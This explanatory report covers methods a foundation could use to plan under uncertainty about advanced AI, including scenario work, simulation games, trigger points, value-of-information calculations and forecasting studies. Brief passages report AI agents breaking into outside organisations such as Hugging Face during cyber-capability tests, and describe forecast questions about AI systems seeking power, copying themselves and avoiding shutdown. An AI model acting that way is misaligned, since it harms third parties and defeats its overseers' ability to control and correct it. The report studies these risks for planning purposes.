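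Gruetzemacher claims that his 2020 dissertation is the first demonstration of a holistic forecasting framework in any field. He tried a survey, interviews, analysis of publications, a Delphi study and two mapping methods of his own, and two of the techniques he demonstrated produced forecasts. This shows that one researcher can carry out the parts of the framework. But no organisation appears to have published an account of running the full cycle, which means making plans from the map and then using the map to choose the next round's questions, so it is unknown whether the framework improves decisions.

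### How researchers have written scenarios of advanced AI

In its 2024 agenda for a programme called AI Clarity, the research organisation Convergence Analysis proposed scenario planning as a complement to forecasting because forecasters had failed to agree. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, superforecasters and experts debated the risk of human extinction from AI for months without their estimates converging. Convergence Analysis planned to collect published scenarios, identify the factors that distinguish them and combine those factors into new scenarios. It would then assess strategies by how well each one did across the whole set.

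They focused on futures in which transformative AI arrives within about ten years, because society would then have little time to adapt. This is a reasonable way to divide research, but someone who tests a plan only against those futures will overrate quick plans. In the foundation's table, testing this way would mean deleting the two right-hand columns. The three-year plan's largest regret would then fall to 1, making it the best of the three.

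*Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) describes in more detail how a think tank, the Centre for Future Generations, developed five scenarios. The think tank's staff began with 25 factors that could change major decisions about AI and kept the nine that depended least on one another. They defined each as something that either happens or does not, such as AI agents making AI research at least three times faster, which gave 2⁹, or 512, combinations. They discarded those they found inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant and grouped the rest into about ten types. They also consulted outside experts along the way.

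The centre published its reasons for discarding combinations, so readers can check them. One rule removes futures that have both a clear front-runner, at least a year ahead of every competitor, and an American lead over China of less than a year, unless there is an international agreement. The staff thought the two could not both be true, but they would be if a Chinese company were a year ahead, because it would be the clear front-runner and America would have no lead. The rule therefore removes a future that a government would want to prepare for. The centre also left out futures in which powerful models are freely available and nobody misuses them on a large scale. It says it did so to keep the number of scenarios manageable, not because such futures were unlikely. A planner therefore can't treat the five published scenarios as the full range of possible futures.

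An organisation can also write a scenario to test a single proposal. AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* recommends trying to write a plausible story in which the proposal makes the world better, and reports that many proposals fail this test. For a treaty to cap the computing power used to train AI, for example, the writer has to say who discovers a secret data centre, how long that takes and what other governments then do. The exercise takes little effort and exposes missing steps. However, a skilled writer can make a poor policy succeed in a scenario, so someone who opposes the proposal should write a second version.

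### Learning from simulation games

One team decides what everybody does in a written scenario, but in a game other people make some of those decisions and can surprise the planner. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) reviews 43 sessions of *Intelligence Rising*, a role-playing game about a race to build advanced AI.

The players form teams that represent governments and technology companies. In each turn, a team chooses up to two policy actions of any kind and decides how to divide its AI research effort, without knowing what the other teams are doing. It can keep some of these choices secret. A facilitator works out the combined effect of all the teams' choices. Each team has its own conditions for winning, but some outcomes make everybody lose. At least 39 of the games included people who worked in AI development or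 governance, or were training to.

In most of the games, companies advanced faster than governments could respond. Government policies tended to be reactive, and even those made ahead of time often did not go far enough. International agreements and threats to their robustness came up repeatedly. Cybersecurity was critical, and unexpected crises could change the course of a game dramatically.

These findings are useful as a list of things to plan for, but the number of games in which something happened is weak evidence of how likely it is in the real world. Gruetzemacher and colleagues say they designed the game so that companies would race ahead unless governments acted early. The game could therefore show how players coped with that problem, but not that the problem will arise. The three facilitators who ran the games also helped to design the game and write the study. They recorded only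 17 of the 43 games on the standard form, so much of the evidence is their memory of what happened. Whether playing changed anyone's later decisions is a question for experiments on scenario planning.

Other designers hope to learn from the players' reasoning. Girven, writing about the *Infinite Potential* crisis simulations, is interested in where experts agree, where their intuitions differ and how the quality of decisions changes as technology speeds up. A foundation could use a game the same way. If every team playing the foundation spends its reserve in the first turn, the board should ask whether it would really hold the money back.

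### Tying scenarios to short-run questions

A planner who has a set of scenarios still has to find out which one she is in. *A Better Crystal Ball* (2020), by J. Peter Scoblic and Philip Tetlock, proposes doing this by combining scenarios with forecasting tournaments. Planners first describe several different long-run futures. For each one, they look for events that would probably happen early if the world were heading that way, and turn them into precise questions that will have answers within months or a year or two. Forecasters then put probabilities on the answers. Planners watch a cluster of questions because no single one can show which future is coming.

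The foundation might ask forecasters whether the US government will take control of a leading AI company's most advanced project by the end of 2027, which bears on whether governments take over. It might also ask whether any leading AI company will cut its planned spending on data centres by a quarter, which bears on whether the endowment is at risk. If forecasters raise their estimate of the chance of a takeover from 5% to 20% in a few months, the board has a warning before one happens.

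The proposal uses the strengths of both methods. Superforecasters have a track record on questions like these, and they do not have to predict the date of transformative AI. But a question helps only if its answer depends on which future is coming. A new record on a mathematics benchmark might be equally likely in all four of the foundation's futures, in which case an accurate forecast of it would not help the board choose a plan.

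Choosing good warning signs is difficult because nobody has seen the event they should precede. *Artificial Canaries* describes a method in which experts map how AI milestones depend on one another and identify the ones that would give early warning. The study is theoretical and leaves testing the method in practice to later research. Until someone does that, a planner should prefer several signs of different kinds to one that looks decisive.

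### Setting a trigger point

The staged plan does well in the regret table only because the board is supposed to change course in time. A trigger point is an observable event, fixed in advance, on which a stated action is to be taken. It turns Collingridge's advice to proceed in reversible steps into a commitment about when to take the next one. For the foundation, a trigger might look like this:

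| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Indicator | METR's estimate of how much faster than its historical rate an AI company is making progress |
| Threshold | A central estimate of 3 or more at any leading company |
| Action | Release half the reserve for work that pays off within two years |
| Owner | The grants director, who does not need a new vote |
| Review date | 1 June 2027, then every six months |

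The foundation's threshold specifies the central estimate, which prevents arguments about whether the top of a range counts. METR's November estimate for Anthropic was about 2, but its range went up to 3. If the threshold had been just "a speed-up of 3", board members could have argued about whether METR's report met it.

A trigger can lead people to the same action even if they distrust one another's forecasts. Suppose an event is four times as likely to happen within the next year if AI is going to arrive early than if it isn't. If the event happens, everyone should multiply their odds of early arrival by four. Someone who began at 25% (odds of 1 to 3) moves to 57%, well above the one-third probability at which the three-year and fifteen-year plans break even. Someone who began at 10% moves only to 31% and still prefers the fifteen-year plan. To persuade both, the ratio has to be at least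 4.5. The board can discuss the ratio before the event, when nobody has a result to defend yet.

The threshold must also leave enough time to act. Suppose an AI ability doubles every four months, and the foundation needs a year to find staff and make grants. The ability will double three times in that year, so the threshold must be one eighth of the level the foundation is worried about. If staff check only every six months, they may notice nearly six months late, which adds another one and a half doublings. The threshold must then be about one twenty-third of that level. More frequent checks let the foundation set a higher threshold and wait for stronger evidence.

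### OpenAI's "Critical" level

AI companies have had trigger points for several years, and in 2026 OpenAI applied two of its own. Its Preparedness Framework, a policy on dangerous capabilities, sets levels called High and Critical. In February, OpenAI treated a model as High in cybersecurity for the first time. On 7 August, it said that it "cannot rule out" that an unreleased model called Astra had reached Critical (Reuters, *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra*, 2026). It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet strengthened controls. On 1 September, it confirmed that Astra was its first model at the Critical level (OpenAI, *Path to Astra*, 2026). Two days later, it began releasing Astra to selected customers in a version that refuses advanced requests about cyberattacks.

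OpenAI was right to act on a possibility. If the rule had required proof, work could have continued under the weaker controls for another three and a half weeks. The action was also specific enough for staff to carry out.

But OpenAI's agents had already caused harm before the warning. In July, they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their cyber abilities. OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible, more than two weeks before it announced that Astra might be at the Critical level. It also announced a two-week pause in part of its training in August. Outsiders can't easily tell how much of OpenAI's caution was due to the threshold and how much to the attack.

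OpenAI also judged whether its model had reached the level and whether its safeguards were good enough for release. It may have judged both correctly, but a company that loses money with each week of delay has a reason to find its safeguards sufficient. The owner of a trigger should therefore not be someone who loses money when the action is taken.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it did not have adequate safeguards. In February 2026 it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy and removed the pledge. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

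There is a good argument for the change. If a rival is a few weeks behind, a pause hurts Anthropic a great deal and delays dangerous systems by only a few weeks. A pledge to pause regardless of what competitors did was perhaps never credible. But competitors were always likely to be close when the pledge became hard to keep, so the new exception covers many of the cases in which the pledge would have mattered. Whether Anthropic pauses now also depends on a judgement about other companies' progress, much of which is secret.

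Planners had reason to expect something like this, because the Centre for Future Generations' list of 25 factors included a leading company crossing a threshold in such a policy without having the required safeguards. The centre was very unsure whether the company would stop or find a way to continue. A foundation that had counted on an Anthropic pause for more time would have had to revise its plan in February. A foundation should treat other organisations' promises as uncertain factors in the payoff table, even when it thinks they are sincere.

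A company can still pause after removing a pledge. In August 2026, Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted external tests of its models' cyber abilities and paused some riskier training for several weeks. It did so after its models had broken into three outside organisations during tests, so, like OpenAI, it was responding at least partly to damage already done.

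A foundation can make its own triggers harder to abandon. It could place the reserve with trustees who must release it when an outside body reports the agreed figure. It could also make any change to a threshold wait three months before taking effect, so that nobody can raise the threshold just before the indicator crosses it. These measures also make a badly chosen trigger harder to correct. If a false alarm would be costly, the first action should be small and reversible, such as hiring on short contracts, with a second trigger for spending the rest of the reserve.

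### Reviewing the plan

About seven months passed between the first model OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity and its first at the Critical level. An organisation that reviewed its plan every January would not have considered either one until the following year. But different parts of the plan need different review schedules, because checking an indicator takes an hour and writing new scenarios can take months.

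The foundation's grants director could check the indicators every month and record the result even when nothing has changed. Every six months, the board could ask whether each indicator still measures what it should. For example, AI systems solved nearly all of FrontierMath's problems in 2026, so its scores are no longer informative about further progress. A trigger set at a higher score might never go off, and the board could wrongly conclude that progress had slowed. The full set of scenarios probably needs redoing once a year, the interval that Gruetzemacher suggests for his framework, or sooner if an event fits none of them.

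At each review, the board should write down what it changed and why, including any trigger that went off without leading to action. If it has ignored the same trigger twice, either the threshold is wrong or the board was never willing to take the action. If the board was unwilling, it should rescore the staged plan assuming the reserve stays unspent, which would lower the plan's score most in the futures where AI arrives early.

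## Ranking research questions by what their answers are worth

Before it commits its money, the foundation could pay for more research, such as a study of whether AI is speeding up AI development, a new survey on when transformative AI will arrive, or forecasts of next year's AI revenue. To choose among them, it can estimate how much knowing each answer would improve its spending decision.

### The value of information

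Decision theorists call this gain the value of information. It is zero if no answer would change the decision. The formula is:

VOI = Σ P(s) × max E(a | s) − max E(a)

Here s is a possible answer, P(s) is the chance of getting it, and E(a | s) is the expected value of plan a once that answer is known. E(a) is the expected value of plan a now. Each maximum is over the available plans. Research lets the foundation pick a different plan for each answer instead of one plan for every case.

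At a 25% chance of early arrival, the fifteen-year plan is worth 7.0 and the three-year plan 6.25, so the foundation expects 7.0 without research. Suppose it could learn for certain whether AI will arrive within five years. There is a 25% chance that the answer is yes, in which case it would choose the three-year plan and score 10. Otherwise it would choose the fifteen-year plan and score 8. The expected score is 0.25 × 10 + 0.75 × 8 = 8.5, so knowing the answer would add 1.5.

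No study could provide perfect knowledge, but the value of perfect knowledge is an upper limit on what any study is worth. If the foundation's results are proportional to its budget, that limit is 18% of the budget (1 − 7/8.5), so the board can reject a proposal that costs a fifth of the budget however good the researchers are.

A more realistic study might show which of the foundation's two forecasting sources is right. The study has a 30% chance of supporting source A, which would raise the probability of early arrival to 60%, and a 70% chance of supporting source B, which would lower it to 10%.

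| Answer | Chance | New probability of early arrival | Three-year plan | Fifteen-year plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source A is right | 30% | 60% | 8.0 | 5.6 |
| Source B is right | 70% | 10% | 5.5 | 7.6 |

Choosing the better plan in each row gives an expected score of 0.3 × 8.0 + 0.7 × 7.6 = 7.72, so the study adds 0.72. All of the gain comes from the top row, where the foundation switches plans and scores 2.4 points more than it would have without the study (0.3 × 2.4 = 0.72).

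Tomasik (2007), in *Expected value of information*, warns that it can be misleading to define the value of information as the change in expected value before and after learning it. In the bottom row, for example, the foundation's expected score rises from 7.0 to 7.6 if it learns that B is right, but it gains nothing from learning this because it would have followed the fifteen-year plan anyway.

A study that could move the probability only to 20% or 30% is worth nothing to a foundation choosing between these two plans, because both figures are below its break-even probability of one third. If the foundation can divide its budget, such a study may be worth a little, but in Cook's model small updates rarely gained much.

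The probabilities after each possible answer, weighted by how likely that answer is, also have to average to the present probability, as they do here (0.3 × 60% + 0.7 × 10% = 25%). If a researcher says her study will probably raise the probability and could not lower it, she should raise it before doing the study.

The ceiling depends on where the foundation starts:

| Current probability of early arrival | Value of knowing for certain |
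|---|---|
| 5% | 0.3 |
| 25% | 1.5 |
| 33⅓% | 2.0 |
| 60% | 1.2 |

Perfect knowledge is worth most at the break-even probability, where the two plans are equally good on average but one will turn out much better. Research is also usually worth more when a belief is less resilient, as the online entry *value of information* points out. The foundation's 25% is an average of 60% and 10%, so good evidence could move it a long way.

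### Cost, delay and failure

The study is worth 0.72 only if it is free, immediate and certain to succeed. If it takes a year instead, the foundation can start the fifteen-year plan while it waits, so the delay matters only if the foundation switches plans after seeing the answer. The three-year plan would then start late and score 9 instead of 10 after an early arrival. At a 60% chance of early arrival, its expected value falls from 8.0 to 7.4, which reduces the gain from switching to 1.8 and the value of the study to 0.3 × 1.8 = 0.54.

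Suppose the study also has a one in three chance of ending without a clear answer. That leaves a gain of 0.36 points. If the study costs 2% of the budget, the foundation gives up about 0.15 points of results to pay for it, so the net gain is 0.21 points. The study is still worth buying, but it is worth less than a third of what it first seemed. The foundation should pay at most about 5% of its budget for it.

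The board should also consider what it will learn without funding a study. If METR is going to publish another estimate of the speed-up at AI companies in six months, a study that would reach the same conclusion in five is worth only what the foundation can do with the extra month.

### Measuring how informative a question is

A forecasting platform can't do this calculation for its readers because it doesn't know their plans or payoffs. The Forecasting Research Institute has instead measured how far the answer to a question would shift someone's belief about a later outcome. It calls this measure "value of information" too, but "informativeness" is a clearer name because the formula doesn't include a decision.

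Let U be the later outcome and c the event that the question asks about. The measure uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard way of comparing two probability distributions. For a belief that moves from p to q, this is:

D(q, p) = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))

The informativeness of the question is the expected divergence:

I = P(c) × D(P(U | c), P(U)) + P(not c) × D(P(U | not c), P(U))

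A question therefore scores well only if the event has a reasonable chance of happening and would change the forecaster's mind. The institute's code page gives an example of a question that scores zero. A forecaster called Eve puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 3%. She thinks there is a 15% chance of a cyberattack that kills or injures at least 100 people before 2030, but her forecast would stay at 3% whether or not it happened.

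Someone who is already nearly certain about U has little left to learn, so McCaslin and colleagues divide I by the highest score that person could give any question. That maximum is −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p), where p is P(U), and a question would reach it only if its answer revealed U.

For example, one superforecaster gave a 0.5% chance that, by 2030, AI systems would shut a large number of people out of things like their bank accounts, elections or the internet. The same forecaster put the risk of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.1%, rising to 10% if AI systems did shut people out in this way by 2030.

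1. If the event doesn't happen, the risk must be (0.1% − 0.5% × 10%) / 99.5%, or about 0.05%.
2. The divergence is 0.3666 if the event happens and 0.00015 if it doesn't.
3. The informativeness is 0.005 × 0.3666 + 0.995 × 0.00015 = 0.00198.
4. The maximum for someone who starts at 0.1% is 0.00791, so the question achieves 25% of it.

That score is very high for an event with a one in 200 chance because half of the risk this person sees comes from futures in which the event happens.

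The measure improves on the "evidence ratio" proposed earlier in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*. That ratio is the difference between forecasters' average beliefs after a yes and after a no, divided by how much the forecasters disagree after each answer. A question scores higher if forecasters would agree more once they knew the answer, but the ratio leaves out how likely the event is. A question about a nuclear attack on Tokyo could therefore score extremely well, although almost everyone expects the answer to be no.

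### Conditional trees

The same proposal described conditional trees, which McCaslin and colleagues tried out between May 2022 and October 2023. A conditional tree starts with an early event, branches on whether it happens, and continues through later events to the outcome of interest. In their study, the outcome was human extinction from AI by 2100, defined as the population falling below 5,000.

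The researchers interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters for about an hour each. They asked each person to name events that had at least a 10% chance of happening and would greatly change their forecast, usually one each for 2030, 2050 and 2070. They offered $1,000 to anyone whose interview led to one of the best questions. A separate team then rewrote the suggestions as 75 questions with precise rules for deciding the answer.

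Eight superforecasters rated all 75 questions, spending about a minute on each. The researchers used these ratings and others from colleagues standing in for the experts to choose which questions should get about 20 minutes. The superforecasters gave careful ratings to 13 questions from the interviews and 10 popular ones from the forecasting platforms Metaculus and Manifold.

| Question | Origin | Average share of maximum |
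|---|---|---|
| By 2050, AI unintentionally kills over a million people, and experts think the response has not noticeably reduced the risk | Interviews | 6.34% |
| By 2030, AI systems shut many people out of money, voting, travel or other essentials | Interviews | 3.55% |
| Revenue from deep learning doubles every two years until 2030 | Interviews | 1.68% |
| By 2050, developers shut down an expensive AI system that has tried to gain power | Interviews | 1.59% |
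| By 2030, experts think a pathogen that could cause extinction is feasible and cheap | Interviews | 1.37% |
| By mid-2027, OpenAI says it has solved the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence | Platforms | 0.28% |
| By 2030, an AI passes a particular version of the Turing test | Platforms | 0.27% |

Nine of the 13 interview questions scored higher than all 10 platform questions. Among questions with answers due by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative (p = .025). Among later questions, they were on average eleven times as informative, but the difference was not statistically significant.

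The comparison favours the interview questions, because most of them had already done well in the quick round, which involved some of the same superforecasters. The researchers chose the platform questions for their popularity. As a check, they included two interview questions drawn at random from the bottom half. The result is good evidence that interviewing experts and then selecting questions for informativeness works better than selecting them for popularity, but it doesn't show that all 75 questions would have been nine times as informative on average.

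The scores of individual questions are much less reliable. Most of the average for the 2030 question about essentials comes from the one superforecaster who gave it 25% of the maximum. The other seven must have averaged about 0.5%, which would still rank the question above every platform question but well below the question about revenue. None of the differences between individual questions was statistically significant. The quick round was also a poor filter. It had eliminated the question about a million deaths, which got the highest score of all when the researchers brought it back for a later survey.

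Very low probabilities are hard to judge consistently. Between July 2023 and early 2024, one superforecaster's estimate of extinction risk rose from 0.1% to 0.4% and another's from 1% to 4.2%. These roughly fourfold increases may have come from events or more thought, but they are larger than the change most of the questions would have caused. Many forecasters also struggled at first to give conditional forecasts that were logically consistent with their overall forecast.

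The ranking also depends on whom the researchers ask. They surveyed 11 experts worried about AI, each of whom rated only a few questions. These experts put the risk of extinction at 17% on average, compared with 0.25% for the superforecasters. Their top question, whether there would still be no well-aligned AGI by 2070, scored 15% of the maximum among them and 0.4% among the superforecasters.

All this took more than 20 interviews and a team of question writers, and the experts were much less willing to rate questions than to suggest them. McCaslin and colleagues recommend shorter interviews that lead to one or two questions each. Language models could also help. *The promise of conditional forecasting for parameterizing our models of the world* describes a 2023 conference session where half the room wrote questions and the other half judged them, without knowing which came from a specially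 trained version of GPT-3.5. On average, the judges found the model's questions more informative. The test was very small and the model is now years out of date, but the result suggests that an organisation could get a first list of candidates with little effort.

Even the best questions leave most of the uncertainty unresolved. The average interview question with an answer due by 2030 achieved about 1.2% of the maximum, so a ninefold difference is still small in absolute terms.

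### When the two rankings differ

The answer to a question can shift beliefs a great deal without affecting any decision. Frankel and Kamenica (2019), in *Quantifying Information and Uncertainty*, studied which measures of information match the value of information in some decision problem. Kullback–Leibler divergence does, but the straight-line distance between the old and new beliefs does not. The institute's measure matches the value of information to a forecaster who must report a probability of extinction and receives a logarithmic score for accuracy. The foundation instead has to choose a spending plan, which has different payoffs.

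We can see how much this matters by applying the institute's formula to the foundation's own uncertainty, with early arrival as the outcome. The probabilities below are invented.

| Question | Possible beliefs about early arrival | Share of maximum informativeness | Value to the foundation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which source is right? | 60% (30% chance) or 10% | 24% | 0.72 |
| Will a leading AI company cut its data-centre plans by a quarter? | 4% (25% chance) or 32% | 9% | 0 |
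| Will METR estimate a speed-up of 3 at any company within a year? | 45% (20% chance) or 20% | 4% | 0.21 |
| A narrow survey of dates | 20% (50% chance) or 30% | 1% | 0 |

The question about data centres is twice as informative as the one about METR, because a cut would almost rule out early arrival. But the foundation would choose the fifteen-year plan whatever the answer. METR's estimate would usually change the board's beliefs less, but in one case out of five it would lead the foundation to switch plans.

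A question can also be worth answering when the answer would not change the estimated risk of catastrophe. Suppose a funder can support either a national law or an international treaty, at the same cost, and the risk of catastrophe is 5% whether or not all the leading AI companies are in one country. If they are, the law would cut the risk by 2 percentage points and the treaty by 0.5. If they are not, the law would cut it by 0.2 points and the treaty by 1. If the two cases are equally likely, the law is the better choice, with an expected cut of 1.1 points. A funder who knew which case held would choose the better policy in each, for an expected cut of 1.5 points. The answer is therefore worth a further cut of 0.4 points, although its informativeness about catastrophe is zero, like that of Eve's cyberattack.

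The institute's measure also doesn't account for when the answer arrives. The deadline is 2050 for its top question and 2070 for the experts' favourite. A board that votes next March can't wait for either answer, but it could watch how forecasts on the two questions change.

The measure also does not distinguish good news from bad news. The experts in the conditional trees study thought extinction would be almost twice as likely if AI systems shut people out of essentials. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary found this surprising, because such an event might reduce the risk by frightening governments into acting. The researchers replied that only four to six experts had rated each question, and that the worried participants in another of their projects had lowered their forecasts when they imagined a series of deadly incidents. An advocate needs to know which view is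 right, because if incidents lead governments to act, it is worth having a draft law ready for the next one.

McCaslin and colleagues argue that if the final outcome has a strong bearing on present policy, events that predict it must be relevant to policy too. This is a reasonable way to find candidate questions, and ranking them by informativeness has an advantage when many organisations will use the answer. Organisations have different break-even probabilities, so an update that is useless to one may change another's plan. But in the cycle that McCaslin and colleagues propose, researchers ask policymakers for feedback only after writing the questions and collecting the forecasts. Asking policymakers at the start what they might do differently would take less effort.

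*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* suggests a way to take the decision into account. Forecasters estimate the risk with and without a policy, assuming that governments adopt it immediately, and divide the reduction in risk by the policy's cost. If they do this for each policy on each branch of a conditional tree, the funder can see whether an early event would change which policy reduces the risk most per dollar. Assuming immediate adoption separates the policy's effect from the conditions in which governments would adopt it. However, nobody can check these estimates afterwards, because nobody sees what would have happened if governments had chosen differently.

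### Cruxes and disagreement

Another reason to pay for research is to settle an argument. A crux is a question whose answer would substantially change someone's view or bring two disagreeing sides closer. If half of a board wants to spend quickly and the other half slowly, the board may hope to find a single question whose answer would bring them together.

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes an attempt to find such questions through an adversarial collaboration, a project in which people who disagree work together to find out why. The Forecasting Research Institute recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 domain experts who were concerned about AI. For eight weeks in April and May 2023, they read background material, argued online and on video calls, and looked for cruxes that would have answers by 2030. The median sceptic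 spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

The sceptics and the concerned group hardly converged. The sceptics' median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Many participants said the project's arguments were not the reason for their changes. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the gap.

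One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself without help and avoiding shutdown. Theoretical arguments had not persuaded most of the sceptics, but a demonstration would change their forecasts. The concerned group would be reassured if years passed without one. The groups' other leading cruxes mostly differed. The concerned group's were about progress in alignment research, while the sceptics' were about lethal technologies and AI systems that seek power. Near-term economic effects were not a strong crux for either group, although they could matter a lot to a foundation that retrains workers.

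The researchers calculated that learning the answer to one of the top cruxes would, on average, close about 5% of the gap between the median pair, or 1.2 of 22.7 percentage points.

There is a mathematical reason to expect that answering a question will narrow a disagreement only slightly. Suppose two people disagree about a risk but agree on how likely some event is, and the more worried of them will stay more worried whether or not the event happens. Each person's possible later estimates of the risk, weighted by their probabilities, must average to that person's current estimate, so the expected gap between the two people, in percentage points, equals the current gap. If learning whether the event happens could reverse their positions, the expected gap would be larger than the current one. Learning the answer can therefore be expected to bring them closer only if they disagree about how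 likely the event is.

For example, suppose a concerned forecaster puts the risk at 25%, and would move to 30% if a dangerous ability appears and 5% if it doesn't. She gives the ability an 80% chance of appearing. A sceptic gives it a 20% chance and will keep his risk estimate near 0.1% either way. The institute combines their probabilities by taking the geometric mean of the odds, which are 4 and ¼ here, so the combined probability is 50%. The gap between their risk estimates would be about 30 points if the ability appears and about 5 if it doesn't, so the expected gap falls from 25 points to about 17. The cruxes that the participants actually found reduced the expected gap by far less.

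Most of their disagreement was about what happens later. Both groups thought it very likely that AI would outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive tasks by 2100 (90% for the median sceptic and 88% for the median concerned participant). But the median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045 in the concerned group and 2450 among the sceptics. The groups gave similar chances of a severe outcome within the next thousand years, such as extinction or a large fall in population or well-being (40% in the concerned group and 30% among the sceptics). Most of these forecasts can't be tested by 2030.

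The study was small, and the organisers chose people because they disagreed strongly, so a typical board may converge more easily. Adversarial collaborations in other fields have had mixed results. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration* (2026) draws on a survey and interviews with 29 scholars from 13 completed collaborations. About 34% reported that somebody had changed their beliefs, 24% reported no change, and 41% said it was complicated. The sample excluded scholars who gave up before the end, so these figures may be too favourable.

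A divided board should therefore not pay for a near-term forecast mainly in the hope of producing agreement, which it may not need. Members who put the risk at 0.1% and 20% could both support a grant to test AI systems for dangerous abilities, for example, because each would change their forecast if the results surprised them.

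## Ranking research questions by expert judgement

The foundation could calculate the value of answering each of three or four questions, but it could hardly do this for forty. Asking experts to rate the questions takes less work and would shorten the list.

### The 2020 Delphi study

*Forecasting AI Progress* (Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues, 2020) reports a Delphi study on what AI forecasters should work on. The organisers invited 32 experts, most with experience in economics, technological forecasting or AI forecasting. Fifteen took part: five from universities, four from companies, four from nonprofits and two from governments. The participants first wrote, at any length, which questions and methods researchers should prioritise. The organisers merged similar answers and sent the lists back for comment. Twelve of the 15 participants then rated 38 questions and 29 methods from 1 to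 5, separately for importance and feasibility.

The experts rated how to validate forecasts of AI progress as the most important question (4.62), followed by how to use forecasts to inform decision makers (4.54) and which questions matter for practical, near-term decisions (4.48). They rated the implications of timelines at 3.68, below the average of 3.83 for all the questions. Gruetzemacher and colleagues suggest that timelines are less valuable than they could be because they give dates for abstract, poorly defined events.

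Of the methods, participants rated hybrids of statistics and human judgement most important, at 4.52. Extrapolating trends scored 4.07, prediction markets 3.18 and forecasting tournaments 2.99. The low ratings for markets and tournaments probably don't reflect hostility to forecasting platforms, since five of the 15 participants had helped to develop them.

Anyone who reuses the ratings should take them from the study's appendices. The main text describes validation as the most feasible question and literature reviews as the most feasible method. But in the appendices, the question of how to aggregate and report metrics has a higher feasibility rating than validation (4.31 against 3.84), and having experts adjust a model's output has a higher rating than literature reviews (4.60 against 4.43).

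### Combining importance with feasibility

To turn the two ratings into one ranking, a funder could reasonably rank questions by importance alone or multiply importance by feasibility. Multiplying the raw ratings treats a question rated 4 for importance as twice as important as one rated 2, which the experts never said. Each extra point might instead mean that the answer is twice as valuable, which would make a 4 four times as valuable as a 2. The last column below uses that assumption and then multiplies by feasibility.

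| Question | Importance | Feasibility | Rank by importance | Rank by product | Rank if each point doubles the value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| How to validate forecasts | 4.62 | 3.84 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| How to use forecasts to inform decision makers | 4.54 | 3.34 | 2 | 9 | 3 |
| Which questions matter for near-term decisions | 4.48 | 3.83 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| How effective long-term forecasting can be | 4.10 | 2.13 | 12 | 35 | 29 |
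| How to aggregate and report metrics | 4.09 | 4.31 | 14 | 2 | 4 |
| Who the audiences are and how to report to each | 3.78 | 4.24 | 21 | 6 | 13 |
| What timelines imply | 3.68 | 3.14 | 26 | 27 | 26 |

The question about validation ranks first under all three rules, and the one about near-term decisions ranks in the top three, so a funder could choose either without first choosing a rule. The question about informing decision makers ranges from second to ninth place. A funder who considered only questions of at least average feasibility would exclude it, because its feasibility rating of 3.34 is 0.01 points below the average.

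### How much to trust the ratings

Eight people rated the importance of validation. If one of them had given it a 4 instead of a 5, its average would have fallen to about 4.50, and using forecasts to inform decision makers would have ranked first. The 0.94-point gap between validation and the implications of timelines deserves more weight because it is slightly more than twice its standard error, if we treat the two sets of ratings as independent.

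Participants could skip items, and many did. Most questions received between 7 and 11 ratings, and three of the methods received only two each. The experts saw a summary of the group's suggestions before rating them, but they never saw one another's ratings or had a chance to revise their own. The optional discussion between the rounds produced two minor comments.

The wording of an item could greatly change its rating. The experts gave only 3.00 to the question of how to develop a broader discipline for measuring AI progress, similar to the study of human intelligence. They gave 4.20 to a closely related method, combining results into metrics that allow comparison with humans. Gruetzemacher and colleagues suspect that the question scored low because they worded it imprecisely. They also accidentally left the question "What are the most important forecasting targets?" out of the ratings.

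A larger panel would have corrected some of these problems, but its ratings would still not have been tied to a decision or a budget. An expert who rates a question 5 for importance might mean that the answer would change government policy, or that it would settle an argument among forecasters. Feasibility ratings are just as ambiguous, since one project rated 4 could take a month and another five years. The foundation needs to know whether an answer would make it switch between its three-year and fifteen-year plans, and a rating on a general scale cannot show that.

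Most participants were also researchers or builders of forecasting tools, rather than people who use forecasts to make decisions. Gruetzemacher and colleagues recognised that experts could produce well-defined questions that were no use to decision makers. They proposed showing policy professionals and executives past technology forecasts and asking which would have most improved their decisions. They thought even a small survey could be useful, especially if researchers conducted it as interviews.

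Good Judgment, a forecasting company, says in *Not So Fast* that it already takes its question topics from decision makers. That helps it choose topics its clients care about, but clients can be curious about answers that wouldn't change what they do. Decision makers may also overrate topics in the news and know little about which questions researchers can answer. It would make sense for decision makers to rate importance and for forecasters to rate feasibility.

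### What researchers have built since

Some of the highly rated work now exists. METR's estimates of task length measure what AI can do by the time a skilled person would need, which is the kind of comparison with humans that the panel rated at 4.20. These estimates require data on how long people take. The panel rated collecting comparable data on human performance below average for importance (3.52) but high for feasibility (4.15). A funder who followed only the importance ratings could have passed over data needed for the higher-rated comparison.

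Researchers have also combined benchmark results into capability indices, in line with the panel's view that aggregating metrics was important and unusually feasible. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel lets researchers compare experts' short-run forecasts with what happened.

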